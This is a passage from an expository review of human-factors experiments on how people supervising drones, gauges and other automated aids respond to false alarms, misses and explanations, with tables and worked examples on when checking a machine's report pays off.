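To tell whether people depended on the aid too much, we have to compare each rate with what correct judgments would have produced. A student who judged every trial correctly would have complied with 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms, since only 40 of the 72 were true. Students with this aid actually complied with 67%, which was too high, even though they trusted alarms less than anyone else in the experiment.

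Students whose alarms were wrong nearly half the time still responded to 93% of the true ones, but took an average of 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with a perfect aid. They were apparently checking the gauge first, which is sensible when an alarm is so unreliable. How much harm the delay does depends on what else the person has to do.

### Where pilots looked

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots to study the effects of repeated false alarms. Each pilot flew a simulated drone to a series of targets, inspected them through its camera and looked for smaller, camouflaged objects on the way. The pilots also had to notice ten failures on a set of gauges. Each failure lasted 30 seconds and counted as missed if the pilot hadn't noticed it by then.

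One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one that alerted the pilot to every failure. The other two aids were 60% reliable, by the researchers' count. One gave three false alarms and missed one failure, while the other gave one false alarm and missed three. Failures happened during simple flying or while the pilot was busy inspecting something.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
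|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Average response time when busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first look at the gauges when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Share of looking time spent on the gauges when not busy | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |

Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges as soon after an alert as those with the perfect aid. Between alerts they watched the gauges more than any other group did, probably at the expense of the camera view. They spotted 61% of the camouflaged objects, compared with 89% for pilots without an aid, although the differences between groups on this task could be due to chance.

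Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert. Wickens and colleagues estimate that these pilots then took about seven seconds longer than pilots with the perfect aid to confirm that the alert was true. Pilots had only 30 seconds for each failure, so delays like these must have turned many late responses into misses. When pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure.

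Pilots with either unreliable aid did worse than pilots with none. The evidence that false alarms hurt performance more than misses is weaker. Each group had about ten pilots or fewer, and the reported p-value of 0.04 for the difference between 42% and 58% appears to come from a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. The figures for unaided pilots are also inconsistent. On average, these pilots responded before they first looked at the gauges, probably because the two averages cover different sets of failures.

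An aid's value depends on how well people do without it, so the threshold of about 70% reliability that Wickens and colleagues give, below which an aid stops being useful, can't be a general rule. In this experiment, unaided pilots already caught 92% of the failures when busy. *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens, Dixon and Johnson, 2006) used a drone simulator in which the aid looked for military targets that were very hard to see, and an aid that was only 60% reliable helped. Even so, people did worse when the researchers told them to prioritize the task with a false-alarm-prone aid.

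### Do false alarms also reduce reliance?

If false alarms and misses have separate effects on supervisors, a designer can choose which behaviour to protect. A low alarm threshold would make supervisors slower to respond to alarms but leave them free to do other work when there is no alarm. Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested unreliable aids in two simulated-drone experiments with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. False alarms were associated with worse detection of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. They concluded that the two effects were "relatively independent".

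In their technical report on the gauge experiment, Dixon and colleagues interpret those drone results differently. They say that false alarms had seemed to affect both compliance and reliance, but that the measures of the other tasks were too crude to settle whether they did. They therefore gave students a joystick task, which continuously records how much attention is left over.

The false-alarm-prone aid in that experiment never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until the voice alarm sounded, but they evidently still checked it. Before any alarm sounded, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for students with the miss-prone aid and about 100 to 130 for those with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two unreliable aids could be due to chance, but the difference between the false-alarm-prone aid and the perfect one is unlikely to be.

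The agreement rates don't show this loss of reliance. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid agreed with it 92% of the time when it was silent, but people can agree with a silent aid after checking that it is right. A drone supervisor who never contradicts the software may also spend a lot of time watching video that the software has already searched correctly.

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. The voice spoke in 72 of the 80 trials, and the interruptions alone may have distracted the students. Students may also have kept watching the gauge so they could judge the next alarm quickly, although their slow responses are evidence against this. Or perhaps false alarms are easier to notice than misses, and people who notice many errors come to distrust the aid altogether.

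Other results conflict with the idea that false alarms reduce both compliance with alerts and reliance on the system when it is silent. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots watched for nearby aircraft while doing a tracking task. When the alerts were more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied less but tracked better, as Meyer's model predicts.

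Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested whether people respond differently to false alarms and misses because one is more noticeable than the other. Their 68 participants supervised simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid, and the researchers made its false alarms and misses equally noticeable. According to *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, a presentation by the psychologist Yusuke Yamani, one of the researchers, the aid was either perfect or 70% reliable, and the less reliable version made both kinds of error or mainly one. Yamani also reports that trust grew during the experiment only among people with the perfect aid.

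Both kinds of error lowered trust by about the same amount. Compliance was lower with the false-alarm-prone aid, and reliance was lower with the miss-prone one. This supports the basic pattern in a drone task with a larger sample than the Illinois experiments. It also suggests that false alarms are no worse for trust than misses once people notice both equally. But Jackson and colleagues measured reliance by agreement, a measure that did not reveal the extra checking in the gauge experiment. False alarms may therefore still take up attention while the aid is silent.

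Supervisors of real drones are usually more likely to notice a detector's false alarms than its misses, because they may never learn that it missed a person. They are therefore likely to overestimate the share of its errors that are false alarms.

### When one drone is unreliable

Someone who supervises several drones may judge all of them by the worst one, a pattern researchers call system-wide trust. In *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013), people monitored eight gauges, each with its own aid. Seven aids were always right and one was right 70% of the time. The errors of that one aid also made people depend less on the other seven. False alarms reduced both compliance with and reliance on those seven more than misses did.

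Austin Jackson, who also led the experiment with 68 participants, studied trust in drones for his master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (2026). Participants monitored two drones flying to their destinations while managing a collision-avoidance aid. One drone was 60% reliable and the other 90%. The less reliable drone lowered participants' trust in the more reliable one and their use of it. The thesis summary also calls the better drone "perfectly reliable", which conflicts with the 90% figure. The discrepancy matters because some distrust of a drone that errs one time in ten is justified.

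Experienced pilots may be better at judging each drone separately. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues, mostly from the US Air Force, put 13 fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. Each pilot oversaw four simulated drones in six scenarios, four of which included an unreliable drone. The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. However, with only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Lyons says that others need to repeat it. The pilots also had to watch each drone for errors, which would have helped them remember which one was at fault.

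Whether a supervisor should distrust the other drones after one raises a false alarm depends on what caused the error. Drones in the same search often run the same detector, so if one mistakes wet rocks for people, the others probably will too, and it is reasonable to distrust all of them over rocky ground. If the error came from a dirty lens on the first drone, distrusting the others would be a mistake. A supervisor who sees only "person detected" and a picture with no one in it can't tell which cause was responsible.

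### Telling people how often the alarm is false

If supervisors misjudge a detector because they have to learn from experience how it errs, telling them its error rates might help. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*. They had 70 people look for mines in sonar images of the seabed, with an aid that drew a box round anything it classified as a mine. There were two blocks of 100 images, and half the images contained a mine. The aid was right for 83% of the images in both blocks, but the researchers changed its threshold between blocks.

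| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Mines found | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Alarms that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Silences that were right | 80% | 88% |

Half of the participants learned the false-alarm rate before each block. The others knew only that the aid was imperfect and that its false-alarm rate could change. This uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms, and their response criterion fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's criterion barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09.

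So doubling the number of false alarms made uninformed people follow the aid's tendency, which is the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. This is probably because they got no feedback. Students in the gauge experiment saw the screen flash green or red after every trial, so they soon learned how bad their aid was. Knocton's participants could discover a false alarm only by recognising that the shape in the box was not a mine, which is hard for a novice.

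Knowing the rate made people trust the aid more, but it didn't make them significantly better at telling mines from other objects. By their second block without the aid, participants were right 84% of the time, compared with 81% or 82% with it. The aid was no more accurate than the participants, so it could do little to help them, whether or not they knew the rate.

The instructions printed in the article also seem to tell the informed group that the setting with more false alarms might find fewer mines, when it found more. This may be a mistake in the article. If participants did read this, it could have made them more cautious about the aid's alarms than the false-alarm rate alone would have.

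Knocton and colleagues suggest telling people in future studies what share of alarms is correct. That figure would be more useful to a drone supervisor than the detector's false-alarm rate, but it would have to come from similar searches.

### Why people accept some false reports and ignore others

Across three experiments, people followed wrong reports less often when a larger share of the reports was wrong:

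| Experiment | Machine's reports that were wrong | Wrong reports that people followed |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 6% | 65% |
| Baker and colleagues | about 17% | 56.5% |
| Dixon and colleagues | 44% | 35% |

The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks were so different. Baker's participants had two and a half seconds to identify an object in the dark, while Dixon's students had at least 18 seconds to read a gauge. Still, the direction of the difference makes sense. People rarely find an error when they check a machine that is nearly always right, so they check less and are likely to accept the occasional false report. If they know its alarms are often false, they have good reason to check, but when they are busy they may put it off until it is too late.

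The sonar experiment adds the condition that people have to find out the alarms were false. Drone supervisors will find out at once if the picture clearly shows a rock, but they may never find out if the picture is blurred, as it probably was for many viewers of the DroneResponse video with the false person. A supervisor could therefore learn to dismiss a detector's obvious mistakes quickly and still accept its convincing ones. Nobody seems to have tested this with drones.

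The machines in these experiments also erred more often than those used in real work. Yamani describes the error rate of about 30% in the earlier experiments as "unrealistically high", and the Illinois aids were wrong even more often. The miss-prone aid in the gauge experiment overlooked 32 of 40 failures, and a detector that bad would be unlikely to stay in use. The experiments may therefore exaggerate how quickly people lose trust in a system in real use.

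The share of alarms that are false is different from the overall error rate, and it can be higher in real systems than in the laboratory aids. In the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, the detector with more training flagged about 7% of the images. Because it was right not to flag most of the rest, its overall error rate could have been well below 30% while nearly all of its alarms were wrong. Air traffic control has the same problem, because aircraft rarely come too close to each other. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of the conflict alerts for US aircraft en route were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts classified 313 of 315 alerts in a West African system as false.

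Frequent false alarms don't always produce a cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore true alarms or respond to them slowly. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 real conflict alerts, of which 45% were false. The share ranged from 28% to 58% between control centres, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones, and there was no evidence that they ignored more of them. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, because they were already following the traffic themselves. A drone supervisor who needs the alarm to know which of four videos to watch can't act early in this way.

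## Why do supervisors miss errors they could have seen, and when is it worse?

People sometimes accept a wrong report from a machine that is usually right, even when the evidence against it is on the screen. Researchers have several explanations, which call for different remedies. Quicker checks should help if supervisors skip them to save time, but will do little if supervisors open the video and don't take in what it shows. The best evidence comes from two experiments with a simulated life-support system, in which more than half of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

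### Four explanations

Mosier and Skitka define automation bias as a mental shortcut that replaces checking. If this is the whole explanation, we would expect the people who accept false reports to be those who never checked them, and to skip the check even when they have time.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* puts more weight on attention, which people withdraw from a machine that seems to work well. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how this could build up. Each correct report raises trust, so people check a little less. When nothing goes wrong, they check even less, until a visible failure reverses the process. If so, people should miss more errors when other tasks compete for their attention and after a long run of correct reports, and fewer after they have seen the machine fail.

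People can also look straight at evidence and miss it because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. A supervisor might open the video out of habit, look at the ball and notice nothing odd. The check would be complete and take no longer than usual, but the supervisor could not say afterwards what the video had shown.

Skipping a check can also be a reasonable way to save effort. A supervisor who does this sensibly should check less when checks are slow, and more when errors are common or serious.

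These explanations overlap. For example, someone might save effort by paying less attention to each video, and the result would look like inattentional blindness. It is therefore easier for experiments to show how an error happened than why it happened.

### What people had checked when they accepted a wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system that kept a spacecraft cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits. When a fault occurred, an alarm came on, and the student had to find the cause and order the right repair. They also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

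Fourteen students worked without help. The other 42 had an automated aid that named the cause of each fault. They could check its diagnosis by clicking to reveal tank levels, flow rates and graphs for ten seconds each. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and told them to check before ordering a repair.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, while only one of the 14 students without it (7%) misdiagnosed that fault. Although the unaided group was small, a difference this large is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.02, exact test). This was automation bias in the strict sense, because the contrary evidence was available and nearly everyone without the aid interpreted it correctly.

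The software logged every click. Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings they needed to reject it. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had during earlier faults, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. The two groups had spent about the same time per reading on the earlier faults, so their speed then didn't predict who would miss the error. Students who caught it may have slowed down because they had already noticed something wrong, so the extra time doesn't explain why they caught it.

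The researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students to find out what students had taken in (first described in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*, 2010). This time the simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The student then had to say which readings they had checked and what those readings showed.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
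|---|---|---|
| Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis | 18 of 42 | 11 of 88 |
| Of these, had skipped a necessary check | 7 | 6 |
| Of these, had made every necessary check | 11 | 5 |

Of the five students in the second experiment who had made every check, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway and could not clearly say why. By comparison, four of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all of their readings.

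The short-cut explanation, in its simple form, explains 13 of the 29 errors in the two experiments. Most of the others look like inattentional blindness, but the evidence for that is weak because it depends on four people's memories. A student could have seen the low flow, explained it away and then remembered it as normal. Baker's brain recordings tentatively suggest that people can register an object correctly and still follow the machine.

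Over time, the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, though they continued to open about 93.5% of the essential ones. They also made fewer of the essential checks when these took more work, completing 97.6% for faults that needed only two readings and 91.1% for faults where they also had to adjust the system and watch the result.

The 16 students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted the wrong diagnosis may also have been saving effort, even though they had already spent the time. Opening a reading takes less effort than comparing it with the diagnosis, and students told to check everything may have clicked through the readings as a routine without making the comparison. A drone supervisor who must open the video before pressing "confirm" could easily do the same, and the log would show a proper check.

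The first experiment also compared three versions of the aid. One only named the fault, another also listed the right actions, and the third carried them out once the student agreed. Students with the third version decided fastest, in 20.9 seconds on average compared with about 28 for the others, and skipped more of the laborious checks. But they accepted the wrong diagnosis no more often (5 of 14, compared with 6 and 7 of 14 with the other versions).

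Other researchers did find that more helpful aids do more harm when they are wrong. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. Pilots made worse decisions when the aid gave the wrong location for the ice than when they had no aid, and worse still when it recommended the wrong action. The life-support experiment had 14 students per version, so it could easily have missed an effect like this.

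### When is a check worth the effort?

Whether a supervisor checks too little depends on what a check costs and what it can save. A check pays when:

chance of error × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check

The chance of error here is the share of the drone's reports that are false. Suppose a check takes half a minute and catches 60% of false reports, and a drone that follows a false report loses 20 minutes. Checking a false report then prevents an average loss of 0.6 × 20 = 12 minutes, so checking every report saves time overall only if more than 0.5 / 12, or about 4%, of reports are false. For example, 100 checks take 50 minutes and prevent 24 minutes of delay if 2% of reports are false, or 120 minutes if 10% are.

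A supervisor rarely knows the error rate this precisely. Even if 4% of a drone's reports are false, there is a 44% chance that the first 20 will all be true. The supervisor would have to check about 74 reports in a row, and find them all true, to be 95% confident that the rate is below 4%. So a supervisor who stops checking after a good first hour has probably stopped too soon, even if saving effort is a sensible aim.

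Suppose also that a drone following a ball has a one-in-20 chance of missing a victim it would otherwise have found, and that the rescue service would give up 100 hours of search time to avoid missing a victim. The average loss from following a false report then rises by 300 minutes, from 20 to 320, and checking is worthwhile if more than about 0.26% of reports, or roughly one in 400, are false.

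But checks can also do harm, because a supervisor who looks at the video may dismiss a true report. If supervisors dismiss only 1% of the true reports they check, and each dismissal means missing a victim, then checking a true report loses an average of 60 minutes, far more than the half-minute the check takes.

| What is at stake | Share of false reports above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| A 20-minute diversion | 4.2% |
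| A diversion and a one-in-20 chance of missing the victim | 0.26% |
| The same, but supervisors who check dismiss 1% of true reports | 24% |

The figures are invented, but they show that a supervisor who fears missing a victim has strong reason to check a report and equally strong reason not to dismiss it after a quick look. When the supervisor is in doubt, sending the drone closer avoids most of the harm.

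The economy explanation can fit almost any result if we decide afterwards how much effort a check took. Skitka's students had nothing at stake, so even a glance at the gauge may not have seemed worth the trouble. Testing the explanation would require measuring the effort of checking or varying it deliberately, as Manzey and colleagues did by making some faults harder to check.

### Which conditions make it worse?

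Among the experiments below, those with the life-support simulator counted how often people accepted a wrong report. Most of the recent experiments with simulated drones measured workload, awareness or agreement with the machine. These drone experiments show when supervision becomes harder, but busier or less aware supervisors don't necessarily accept more false reports.

#### Machine reliability

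In the second life-support experiment, half of the students saw the aid make a mistake on the first fault of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students (4.5%) accepted it, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4%) who had not seen the aid make a mistake before. The numbers are small, and the difference is only just significant by an exact test.

The number of correct diagnoses the aid had given in a row made no detectable difference to whether students accepted the wrong one. Six of 44 students accepted it after five correct diagnoses, and five of 44 did so after 20. This counts against the idea that carelessness builds up steadily, at least within a two-hour session. The students may have been about as careless after five correct diagnoses as they would ever become, or carelessness may take weeks to build up.

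An early mistake by the aid affected students' checking for longer than it affected their trust. Their trust ratings dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed high to the end of the session, at 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% among students who had not seen the aid fail. One mistake in 21 diagnoses is an error rate of nearly 5%, so the extra caution was reasonable by the half-minute example above.

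At the University of Central Florida, 131 psychology students each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In one task, they checked whether software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a photograph, then accepted or rejected its recommendation on whether to fire. In an easier task, they counted green diamonds on a map, with the software's count already highlighted. The software was right 60% of the time for about half the students and 86.7% of the time for the rest.

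Students agreed much more often with the more reliable software, as they should have. But at first they tended to agree with the software more often than it was right, which suggests that they accepted some wrong recommendations. The results don't include a separate rate for these errors.

*The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators' Performance, Workload* (2025) concerns automation that stops working. Twenty students used a joystick to keep a crosshair on a target while software handled warning lights, radio calls and fuel pumps. In every six-minute trial except a control, the researchers switched the software off for one, two or all three of these tasks, for a total of one to three minutes.

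The students' workload rose and their tracking became less accurate as failures became more frequent or affected more tasks. Their trust in the software also fell, but it dropped little further from moderate to severe failures. Situation awareness scores did not differ significantly, although the researchers froze each trial only once and asked few questions.

None of this shows how people respond to a false report. When the software stopped, a light stayed red until the student dealt with it, but a drone that has mistaken a ball for a person keeps sending messages as usual. The failure also gave students extra work, while a false report does so only if the supervisor checks it.

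Whether people step in also depends on how serious the problem looks. *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* (2026) describes an experiment in which people watched an autonomous drone system being disturbed and could order an emergency landing. The strength of the disturbance significantly affected whether they intervened, but their reaction times barely differed. The researchers conclude that people intervene once the risk seems to pass a certain level. If so, a drone that flies steadily while following the wrong object may never seem risky enough for people to intervene.

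#### Number of drones

Each extra drone adds reports to check. If every drone sends eight reports an hour and a check takes half a minute, a supervisor of five drones spends 20 minutes of each hour checking. With 15 drones, checking takes the whole hour. Well before that point, each check also delays the next one, so the total time lost to it is more than half a minute.

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, measured how long checks took. Five military drone operators with four to seven years' experience monitored the condition of five simulated drones. At first, they had to open one drone's data at a time and compare 13 values with a paper checklist. This took five minutes per drone, so checking all five would have taken 25 minutes. The operators found most faults late and took an average of 13 minutes to identify the source.

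The researchers then showed all the drones' data at once and labelled each value as normal, a warning or a fault. The time per drone fell to two minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, even with ten drones. But they were no faster at finding the source of a fault or noticing that a drone had left its route. The same five people did every version of the task, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Porat and colleagues concluded from this and later versions that an experienced operator can supervise up to 15 drones efficiently but control only three.

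That limit of 15 drones depends on the labels. Software can label an engine value as a fault by comparing it with the normal range, but it has no such range for "person detected". A supervisor of 15 drones may therefore spot an overheating engine within seconds but never notice a false report of a person.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer display with six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed. The pilots wore a headset that showed simulated drones inspecting buildings in a miniature three-dimensional city. They supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute missions, and the researchers froze each mission three times to ask them questions.

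| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about the drones (out of 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Score on questions about the mission's progress (out of 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness of the drones' condition dropped mainly between fleets of 5 and 10 drones. Part of the drop may come from the questions, since stopped drones are harder to count when there are more of them. The larger fleets also had more GPS failures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more drones from the effect of more failures.

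The fall in points inspected per drone may have little to do with the pilots. The buildings had 532 points, and 15 drones covered about 480 of them, so some drones had little left to inspect by the end.

With five drones, the pilots took manual control more often and adjusted routes to speed up the inspection. With 15, they relied more on the automation and dealt with problems as they arose. One said of the largest fleet, "just let it go; it will be easier that way". Another took control only when the autopilot could not solve a problem, such as a lost GPS signal. This approach makes sense for problems the software can detect, but not for false reports. Xu and colleagues did not stage any false reports, so we don't know how many more the pilots would have accepted with 15 drones.

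#### Several events at once

In simulated flights by Wickens and colleagues, pilots missed failures only when they were busy. This is the clearest evidence that competing tasks lead people to miss problems. But those failures were real, and if a drone makes a false report and needs approval to act, a supervisor who is too busy to respond may do no harm.

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, showed 18 people several hazards at nearly the same time. The hazards were up to three cars converging on a self-driving car in one scenario, and up to three drones converging on another drone in the second. People then reported how many hazards there were, where they came from and in what order, and rated their own awareness and workload.

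When people had only the camera views, they rated their awareness lower in the drone scenario (15.98) than in the car scenario (21.28), and their workload about 15% higher. The drones could come from 14 positions at three heights, while the cars could come from eight positions on the ground. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a more complicated space. The researchers did not compare one hazard with three, so they did not measure the effect of more events.

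In some trials, participants also wore a vest that vibrated to show where each hazard was coming from. When they used the vest with the screens switched off, they rated their awareness of the drone scenario at 21.52, well above their rating with the camera views alone. Adding the camera views to the vest did not change the rating. More than half of the gain came from people finding the situation less demanding, rather than from feeling that they understood it better.

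The simulation generated the vest's signals from the hazards' actual locations. People who had only those signals could not check them, yet they felt more aware than people watching the cameras. A drone supervisor who reads clear messages and never opens the video might feel equally well informed, even when a message is false.

#### Time pressure

Time pressure can come from a deadline or from the delay that checking causes. In the first life-support experiment, the fastest students were those whose aid would start the repair as soon as they agreed, so every second they spent checking delayed the repair.

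Manzey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by Bernd Lorenz and others, who used a similar simulator. In that experiment, the most automated aid waited a fixed time, then began the repair unless the operator vetoed it. Operators with that aid spent more time checking than those with a less automated one. Agreeing early would not have started the repair sooner, so checking during the wait added almost no delay. Manzey and colleagues caution that the comparison is hard to interpret because the conditions differed in time pressure and practice had strong effects. Still, a short fixed wait before a drone acts might encourage checking more than a "confirm" button does.

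Baker's participants also had to hurry, but nobody tested them with more time. In the half-minute example, suppose a five-second glance catches 20% of false reports and the full half-minute catches 60%. With a 20-minute diversion at stake, the glance saves time on average if more than about 2% of reports are false, and the remaining 25 seconds do so only if more than about 5% are. This suggests that when time is short, a quick look is often better than a full check or no check.

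#### Time on watch

During the two-hour session in Florida, students supervising the less reliable software judged the tanks with about the same accuracy for the first 45 minutes. Their accuracy then fell for an hour, to between half a standard deviation and two standard deviations below its starting level, and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the more reliable software, the fall was shorter and smaller. Accuracy on the diamonds declined less than accuracy on the tanks. After 45 minutes, students also let more images expire without looking at them.

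The recovery suggests that the students could still do the task but had stopped trying as hard. They could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and probably made a final effort. Operators in a real search would not have this cue, because they don't know when the search will end.

The researchers had expected tired students to save effort by agreeing with the software more. On the tank task, agreement fell instead. Because there were only two possible answers, the averages reveal something about which recommendations students rejected:

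share of right recommendations accepted = (accuracy + agreement − share of recommendations that are wrong) / (2 × share that are right)

If accuracy and agreement both fall while the software's reliability stays the same, people must be accepting fewer of its right recommendations. They accept more of the wrong ones if accuracy falls more than agreement, and fewer if agreement falls more. For example, when 60% of recommendations are right, accuracy might fall from 70% to 60% and agreement from 60% to 50%. Acceptance of right recommendations would then drop from 75% to 58%, while acceptance of wrong ones would stay at 37.5%.

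The students rejected more of the software's good advice in later periods, but there is no clear sign that they accepted more of its bad advice. This pattern is rough, because each 15-minute period had only seven to nine images of each kind and the software's reliability varied slightly between periods. Still, it counts against the common assumption that tired supervisors leave decisions to the machine.

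Long watches can be tiring even when there is little to do. The Florida students rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100, yet their engagement with the task fell by 1.3 standard deviations. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of them. If they are right, a supervisor whose drones have flown for hours without incident would have less attention to give when one sends a false report, and supervising fewer drones could make the problem worse. The Florida results fit this theory, but they fit a simple loss of motivation equally well.

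Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied more severe fatigue in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*. They kept 36 military personnel, all trained to find threats on the seabed in sonar images, awake for more than 24 hours. The personnel searched such images once without help while still alert, and three more times with software that highlighted possible targets. The software sometimes highlighted harmless objects and missed real targets, and its behaviour did not change between sessions.

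Participants' accuracy with the software held steady as they grew more tired. This doesn't show that the software protected them from the effects of fatigue, because nobody did the task tired without it. They could also have accepted more false highlights as they tired while finding more of the real targets, which would have kept their accuracy steady.

The participants' trust in the software did fall, and their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In this kind of work, the navy uses operators' confidence ratings to help decide what to send to investigate or destroy a suspected threat. A drone supervisor who sends a drone closer only when unsure also relies on their own sense of confidence. When tired, they may confidently accept a false report and take a second look at one that was clearly true.

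## Do explanations help supervisors catch a drone's mistakes?

Explanations usually help people accept a machine's correct advice, but most evidence from experiments with uncrewed vehicles suggests that explanations do little to help people reject wrong advice. In one experiment with drone alerts, people who could question a chatbot about each alert gave up most of their correct first answers when the system was wrong. An explanation is most likely to expose a mistake if it contains something the supervisor can check and the supervisor does check it.

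### Four things an explanation can supply

*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, describes two approaches to reducing over-reliance. One encourages people to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other helps them understand the system and how reliable it is. A drone's explanation can serve either purpose. Suppose a drone searching a wood at dusk reports a person but has actually filmed a tree stump:

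| What the explanation supplies | What appears on the screen | How it bears on the stump |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for the action | "Tracking an upright, motionless figure near the last known position" | Every detail fits the stump as well as a person |
| A confidence score | "Person, 91%" | It helps only if stumps tend to get lower scores than people |
| The image behind the claim | The enlarged video frame | The supervisor may see bark and no arms or legs |
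| The conditions under which the system fails | "At dusk, this detector often mistakes stumps for people" | The supervisor knows to doubt this report but not whether it is false |

How much an explanation should change the supervisor's mind depends on how often it accompanies true and false reports:

odds after the explanation = odds before × (share of true reports that come with it / share of false reports that come with it)

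If the software writes a similar reason for every person it reports, that reason is equally common in correct and mistaken reports, so it should not change the odds that a report is correct. It can still make the report more believable, because it adds details that sound like evidence. But the reason only explains why the software is tracking a person, and assumes that the object is one. A reason can expose a mistake if it includes a detail that the supervisor can check and find to be wrong, for example if it places the "figure" in the middle of a pond.

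The image is more useful because people and stumps look different. Suppose supervisors can make out a human shape in 80% of frames that show a person and think they see one in 10% of frames that show a stump. Failing to see a human shape then multiplies the odds that the report is true by 20/90, or about 0.22. A supervisor who believes that 90% of the drone's reports are true should still put the chance of a person at 67% after seeing no human shape in the frame. If the supervisor knows that only half of the reports at dusk are true, the chance falls to 18%. The image and the warning about dusk are therefore more useful together than either is alone.

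### Showing how the software reached its advice

In human-factors research, "transparency" means showing people what a machine is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people, mostly students, each chose between two uncrewed vehicles for 120 missions. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, and allow for hazards such as thunderstorms along each route. Software recommended one of the vehicles, but it sometimes left out a hazard or miscalculated its effect. People could find these mistakes by comparing the software's figures with the map.

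Half of the participants saw only the software's final scores for each vehicle. The other half also saw which hazards the software had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each, so they could check its reasons one by one. If the software had overlooked a thunderstorm, the thunderstorm symbol was missing from their graph.

The software made no mistakes in 90% of missions for some participants and in 65% for the others. With the 90% software, people who saw the full calculation accepted 35% of wrong recommendations, about the same as the 33% among people who saw only the scores. With the 65% software, people who saw the full calculation accepted 24%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the calculation less closely when they knew the software was usually right. The researchers did not track eye movements, so people may instead have looked at the calculation without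 understanding it.

The evidence for a difference between 24% and 35% is not very strong. The reported p-value of 0.02 appears to come from a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.04. Each participant with the more reliable software also saw at most 12 wrong recommendations.

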